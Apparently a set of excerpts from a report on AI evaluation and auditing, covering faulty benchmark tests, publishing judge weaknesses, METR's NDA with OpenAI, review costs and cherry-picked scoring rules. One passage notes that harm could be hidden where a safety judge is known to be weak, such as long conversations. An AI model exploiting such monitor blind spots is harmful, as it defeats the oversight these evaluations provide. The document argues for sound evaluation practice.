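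Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. The engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the tests, the problem descriptions and the original fixes. A private benchmark with the same faults could mislead people for longer. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep such test sets under controlled access, so that outside reviewers could inspect them without the tests becoming public.

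Most fields in a reporting template do not reveal the test items, so publishing the number of trials, the number of findings and the overall sensitivity gives a developer little to train on. A detailed list of a judge's weaknesses is riskier to publish, because anyone who learns that a judge misses harm in long conversations could hide it there. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for two versions of an audit report would help. The public version could give overall error rates, and regulators could receive the full breakdown.

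Confidentiality can also limit what an auditor may say. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Reviewing the scorer also costs money. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes at least 828 reviews, not counting the second team's checks. An evaluator who cannot afford to review a whole benchmark this way could review a random sample of passes and failures and weight the results to estimate both error rates with much less work.

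When an evaluator publishes results under several scoring rules, a developer can quote whichever figure it prefers. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The evaluator can limit this risk by naming one rule as the main one before the tests begin and reporting the other results to show how much the choice of rule matters.
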